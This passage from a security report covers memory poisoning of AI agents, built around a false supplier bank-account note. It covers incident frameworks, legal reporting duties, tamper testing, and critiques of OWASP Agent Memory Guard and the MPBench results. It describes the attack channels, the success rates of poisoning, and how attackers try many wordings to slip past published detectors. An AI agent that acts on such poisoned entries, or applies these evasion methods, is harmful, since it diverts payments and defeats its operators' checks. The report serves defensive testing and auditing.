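Nelson and colleagues organise incident work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Lineage, tags and snapshots are part of preparation, while quarantine and restoration are part of response and recovery. Their guidance, published in April 2025, replaces a 2012 version, from a time when most organisations finished responding within a day or two. They write that recovery now often takes weeks or months. The guidance no longer describes how to carry out each step, because the details change too quickly and differ too much between organisations, so a firm needs a more specific plan for its agents.

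CoSAI's framework maps these functions to AI systems. For the response, it recommends switching to safe snapshots, limiting access to interfaces and revoking leaked keys. For recovery, it recommends rebuilding from trusted baselines and testing before a full return to service. It also suggests going back to an earlier model, but that wouldn't help the purchasing assistant, because the earlier model would read the same false note.

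The framework's categories can also mislead, because it defines data poisoning as the contamination of training data. A poisoned memory entry fits better under its definition of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker manipulates outside data that the model uses. A team that files the Harrow Paper case under data poisoning might start examining how the model was trained. The framework's library of response plans is more specific, with separate plans for MINJA, AgentPoison and the poisoning of RAG stores. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* describes each plan as covering detection, triage, containment and recovery. The plans are machine-readable, so a security team can load them into its own tools.

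MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has entries for RAG poisoning and agent memory poisoning. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists memory poisoning as ASI06 among its risks for agents. Using these names to classify the attack in the incident record makes it easier to compare with cases at other firms, but the firm still has to work out which RAG or memory entries to restore.

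Nelson and colleagues advise sharing lessons as soon as someone identifies them, often before recovery is complete. In the Harrow Paper case, the firm could require a phone call for every changed account as early as 10 July, while the 306 entries are still under review.

### Reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says this duty becomes binding in 2026, but the EU has since changed the timetable. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates may not apply to Article 73, which is in a different chapter from most of the high-risk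 duties, so a provider should have its lawyers confirm when reporting starts for its system. An assistant that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants from stored notes would be.

Some other duties already apply regardless of that classification. The Cloud Security Alliance names two EU laws. NIS2 covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, and member states had to apply it from October 2024. DORA has covered banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Both can require organisations to report an incident that disrupts important services or systems, whether or not AI was involved.

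Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the unauthorised alteration or loss of personal data is a breach even if nobody outside the firm saw the data. A firm normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If an intruder changed customers' medical notes in an agent's memory, the firm would therefore probably have to report it, but it probably wouldn't if the intruder only changed a company's account number.

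Such deadlines can start when the firm becomes aware of the incident, so the record should show when a suspicion was confirmed. An unreviewed statistical flag on 20 June is different from a failed tag that an engineer confirmed that day but didn't pass on. Contracts with customers, banks and insurers may set shorter deadlines than the law does.

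## Testing whether the monitoring works

If an integrity check has raised no alarms for a year, either nobody tampered with the store or the check stopped running after a software update. To find out which, the firm has to tamper with a copy of the store. The copy should run with the same software and settings as the live system, but with test keys and a payment tool that sends no money.

### Tampering with a copy

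Cryptographic checks give the same result every time, so one run per case is enough if the cases cover everything an intruder could change. The tester starts each case from a fresh copy, makes one change, sends the clerk's request to pay Harrow Paper (plus any audit the case needs), and compares the outcome with this table:

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Alter each covered field in turn | Tag failure |
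| Move characters from the end of one field to the start of the next | Tag failure |
| Remove the tag | Same response as to a wrong tag |
| Copy the entry into another customer's memory | Tag failure when that customer's assistant reads it |
| Swap the vectors of Harrow Paper and Harrow Packaging | Tag failure for both entries |
| Supply a wrong vector before the write service signs | Valid tag, but a mismatch when the auditor recomputes the vector |
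| Delete the entry | Alarm from the look-up by supplier name, and a leaf without text or tombstone at the next audit |
| Put back the March entry after a change of bank | Conflict with the version map |
| Put back the whole database with its old signed root | Conflict with the root kept outside the store |
| Add an entry signed with a withdrawn key | Rejected key |
| Block access to the key service | Payments on hold and no unchecked entries in the prompt |

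The first row takes one test for each covered field. The second row would have exposed the missing field boundaries in Sharma's formula.

In each case the tester should confirm that the right person got the alarm, that the altered text stayed out of the prompt and that the payment stopped. Some software logs a failure and passes the text on anyway.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason, for example because the retriever never returned the altered entry. The tester should therefore repeat the text change with the tag check switched off, and the agent should then try to pay the false account. If it doesn't, the first result didn't depend on the check.

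The firm then runs its routine maintenance on the copy: a planned key change, a database migration, an index rebuild, the removal of duplicates, an authorised erasure and an approved restore. None of these should raise an integrity alarm, because if every migration produces 5,000 tag failures, staff will learn to dismiss them. During the key change, entries signed with either the old or the new key must pass.

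### Replaying ordinary traffic

Statistical checks need a different test because their results depend on the traffic. The purchasing assistant writes 200 entries a day, so 90 days of history contain 18,000 writes, plus the searches from that period. The firm could set its thresholds on the first 60 days and test on the last 30. It should replay events in their original order, because a random split would let the thresholds reflect suppliers and projects that didn't exist yet. The test month should include a bulk import or a month-end closing, since unusual but legitimate work causes many of the false alarms.

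Next, the tester replays the test month 100 times, planting one false bank-account note at a random point in each replay and varying the supplier and wording. Planting all 100 notes in one replay would be quicker, but CleanBase looks for groups of similar entries and a CUSUM counts writes, so both would detect 100 notes more easily than one.

Suppose the detectors flag 70 of the 100 notes within the month, but only 45 before the first payment to the false account. For payments, the useful detection rate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 55%. The average delay would be misleading if the tester computed it only from the 70 flagged notes.

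The replay also measures the analysts' workload. Four false alarms a day, at ten minutes each, take 40 minutes of their time. Over the month, they close 120 false alarms and see at most one real one, which they may close too out of habit. The firm can measure this risk by planting alarms in the analysts' normal queue without telling them which ones are planted. If the analysts recognise 80% of these as attacks, the share of attacks that the firm stops in time falls from 45% to 36%.

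### OWASP Agent Memory Guard

Agent Memory Guard is a free Python library that sits between an agent and its memory and checks every read and write. OWASP offers it as the reference implementation for ASI06, its category for memory poisoning. Its built-in detectors look for passwords, personal data, unusually large entries, changes to protected fields, fields that change unusually fast, and phrases typical of prompt injection.

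The operator writes a policy file that assigns each kind of finding an action: allow, redact, quarantine or block. OWASP's sample policy blocks injection phrases and changes to protected fields, redacts secrets, quarantines oversized entries and allows everything else. The false note "Harrow Paper: new account, ending 9902" is of ordinary length and contains no command or password, so this policy would probably let it through.

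Every decision produces a structured event for the operator's logs. The library can also take snapshots and restore the memory from them. In OWASP's example, the operator labels a snapshot "known-good", but someone still has to establish that the memory was sound when the snapshot was taken.

The library stores SHA-256 hashes as baselines to detect out-of-band tampering. OWASP's description limits these to fields that the operator has declared immutable, and the sample policy declares only one, the user's identifier. Vaishnavi Gudur, who created and leads the project, says in *Your AI Agent Has a Memory Problem* that every entry gets a hash when the agent writes it. A tester can check whether ordinary entries are covered by editing a supplier note in the database and then reading it through the library. The tester can also edit the note again and replace its hash, because an attacker can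 recompute a plain hash without a secret key.

The project's benchmark has 55 cases, 40 attacks and 15 harmless ones. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports 37 attacks detected (92.5%), no false positives and a median delay of 59 microseconds. The library caught every prompt injection and every change to a protected field. Two of the three misses were access tokens. The detector matches only GitHub tokens with exactly 36 characters after the prefix and Google keys with exactly 35, but the test tokens had 37 and 38. Gudur chose fixed lengths to avoid flagging random strings, but this means the detector misses tokens when a provider changes its format.

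The third miss was a 58,913-byte block of data, just under the 64 KB limit. A second rule flags an entry that grows tenfold, but it needs an earlier value for comparison. The benchmark starts every case with an empty guard, so it can't test any rule that depends on history. None of its four attack categories specifically covers edits that bypass the library, so the 92.5% result provides little evidence about the hash baselines.

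### No errors in 15 samples

Kiteworks' *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, a vendor's article, interprets the zero false positives as meaning that the library never blocks legitimate operations. Fifteen samples can't support this. If the true false positive rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false positives in $n$ independent harmless samples is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

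$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 15 samples this is $1-0.05^{1/15}\approx0.181$. The test therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 18%. SENTINEL's clean result on 326 harmless records gives a much tighter bound:

| Harmless samples without a false positive | Highest plausible rate | False alarms a day at 200 writes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 36 |
| 326 | 0.91% | 1.8 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.2 |

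Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives a quick estimate of the bound. The bound applies only if the samples resemble the operator's own traffic. Rahman and Kim measured a far higher rate for their version of SENTINEL with other records.

The detection rate is uncertain too. With 37 of 40 attacks detected, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 98%. Even that range assumes the 40 attacks are a random sample, but the project selected them by hand.

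The same arithmetic casts doubt on the claim in Gudur's *I Scanned 1,000 AI Agent Memory Stores. 12% Were Already Poisoned*. The scan covered about 1,000 entries, not 1,000 stores, and the 12% includes leaked passwords. It found injection patterns in 7% of entries, but a detector that wrongly flags 7% of harmless entries would still pass a test of 15 harmless samples about a third of the time ($0.93^{15}\approx0.34$). The post doesn't mention anyone reviewing the flagged entries, so nobody outside the project can tell how many were attacks.

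### Which version did the benchmark test?

PyPI (2026), the public directory of Python packages, dates version 0.2.2 to 3 May. By early June Gudur had announced version 0.3.0, with a command-line scanner, an interface for other programming languages and a detector based on DistilBERT, a small language model. Version 0.3.0 has seven detectors, including ones for privilege escalation and tool misuse. The 55-case results predate this version, so they don't show how well it works.

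Later descriptions of the product are inconsistent. Gudur (2026), in *Memory Poisoning*, lists entropy analysis, embedding drift and instruction patterns as its layers. Posts from the week before list two other sets, and one of those posts gives a delay of up to 50 milliseconds for 95% of operations, hundreds of times the earlier median. One post also puts the number of attack payloads at more than 200, but its table adds up to 152, and the detection rates in that table work out to about 97% overall, not the stated 92.5%.

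The roadmap planned protection for vector stores in version 0.4.0, scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. There appears to be no public announcement of a release after 0.3.0, though ETSI (2026), a European standards body, lists a demonstration by Gudur at its 19–22 October conference. A buyer should ask for results from the exact version and policy file on offer.

### Attackers who can read the rules

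Gudur told Help Net Security that the rule-based detectors are only a first layer. She argues that knowing the rules doesn't help an attacker change a protected field, because that check depends on the field's name, not the text. Changing an immutable value also always changes its hash. She concedes that the search for secrets is easier to evade, since an attacker can encode a password, split it up or use look-alike letters.

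The point about protected fields is correct but narrow. An attacker can put the same false claim in a field that the policy doesn't protect, and the agent may still act on it.

A fixed attack set underestimates such attackers because it gives each attack one attempt. An attacker can install the open-source library, try different wordings at home and send only one that passes. If each wording had an independent 92.5% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of $n$ wordings passes would be

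$$1-0.925^n,$$

which is 54% for ten wordings and 90% for thirty. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each rejection may need fewer. Developers who fix their detectors against the same 40 attacks also raise the score without necessarily stopping the forty-first.

Gudur plans to expand a companion benchmark, AgentThreatBench, to include attacks written with knowledge of the published rules. Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests hosted by the UK government, has a version of *AgentThreatBench* with 24 samples, ten of them on memory poisoning. Its description doesn't mention attacks written with knowledge of the rules. This version tests whether a live model resists poisoned memory, not whether Agent Memory Guard detects it. A model passes the security test if its answer lacks a certain marker, so an answer that repeats the false claim in other words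 could pass.

Agent Memory Guard's planned interface for private detectors would let a firm keep some rules secret. This would slow an attacker, but she could still learn what gets through by watching which entries the agent later acts on. A better test gives an independent team the code, the policy and a fixed number of attempts, say 500 for each of 50 false claims. The result to report is the share of claims for which the team found a wording that got through.

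### MPBench

*MPBench*, from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tests the path that tags can't protect. It has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Each attack case first checks whether the agent saved the attacker's claim, then starts a new session to check whether the claim affects the agent's response. The attacks use four write channels:

1. Outside text tells the agent to save something.
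2. A standing instruction tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant.
3. The agent summarises a session that has ended or grown too long.
4. The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Both agent systems tested, OpenClaw and HERMES, ran on GPT-OSS-120B. "Used" is the share of saved claims that affected the later session.

| Attack (channel) | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used |
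|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something (1) | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user says "yes" (1) | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it (3) | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact (2) | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success (2) | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
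| Harmful step in a saved procedure (4) | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the success rate of the whole attack. Averaged over the attack types, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES succeeded at both steps. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a tool.

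The researchers then tested four prompt injection detectors. Strong-signal attacks, the first three in the table above, contain commands or obvious repetition, while weak-signal attacks look like ordinary content, as the false Harrow Paper note does.

| Detector | Harmless cases flagged | Attacks detected | Strong-signal | Weak-signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
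| DataFilter | 53.3% | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 45.0% | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 1.0% | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 5.3% | 47.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 8.7% | 61.0% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 2.7% | 61.6% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

PromptArmor did best, but its 67.7% depends on the mix of attacks, about 60% strong-signal and 40% weak-signal. No detector reached half in the last column, which is the relevant one for a firm worried about false bank details. DataFilter flagged harmless cases more often than attacks.

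After retraining, CommandSans detected more attacks, and its false positive rate fell from 45% to 8.7%. The researchers' conclusion that retraining brought no meaningful improvement understates CommandSans's improvement. But even a rate of 8.7% would mean 17 false alarms a day for the purchasing assistant if its notes resembled the harmless cases.

The set-up limits how far these results apply. For e-mail, chat and web pages, the researchers put the attack text straight into the prompt and labelled it as untrusted, which a real agent may not do. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the cases from templates, and PromptArmor runs on the same model, so PromptArmor's score could differ against attacks from other sources. None of the four detectors uses lineage or signed origins, so the benchmark shows a gap in prompt-injection defences but does not test the defences designed to fill it.

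The weakness affects more than one language model. *MemPoison* tested ten undefended agents, and poisoned memory made between 55% and 67% of their responses match what the attacker wanted. Content from tools and other agents had this effect more often than content from users.

### Scripted tests and live models

A deterministic test harness replaces the language model with a script so that the same input always gives the same result, as in MemLineage's nine-cell test. A team can use it to check that a gate refuses a payment when the account number carries an untrusted label, and to catch old faults that return. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* turns known attacks into tests that a team can rerun whenever it changes a prompt, model, tool or memory system.

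The script can't show how often a live model would propose the payment, or whether its summary would keep a link to the web page. If the script always calls the payment tool with a field named "account", the gate may pass every test and still miss a live agent that writes the account number into a free-text comment.

The firm needs both kinds of test. It can run the scripted cases after every software change because they take few resources to run and a failure points to a specific fault. It should run live trials before each release and whenever the model changes, including when the provider updates it. These trials should cover many suppliers, requests and wordings. Repeating one scenario 300 times measures how consistently the model handles it, but gives little evidence about how it handles others.

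### Questions for a buyer or auditor

A vendor who calls a store tamper-evident should be able to answer these questions with a demonstration or a record:

1. Which fields does the tag cover, and who can make a valid one? If the product uses plain hashes, who can change them?
2. Can the auditor pick any entry, edit it directly in the database and watch the alarm arrive?
3. Where is the newest signed root, who can overwrite it, and how many recent writes could disappear without contradicting it?
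4. Does every read go through the check, including cached copies, direct look-ups and the job that writes summaries?
5. What does the agent do when the check can't run?
6. How many integrity alarms did existing customers get last year, and what caused each one? If there were none, when did somebody last trigger one on purpose?
7. Where did this particular entry come from? Chris Latimer, whose company Vectorize sells memory software, names this as the main thing to establish after an attack in Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026). The answer should distinguish a connected tool from an insider.
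8. How many harmless samples support the stated false positive rate, and which version and policy did the vendor test?
9. Had the people who wrote the test attacks read the detection rules, and how many attempts did they get?
10. If the agent reads a false account number on a web page and saves it through the normal write path, which control stops the payment?
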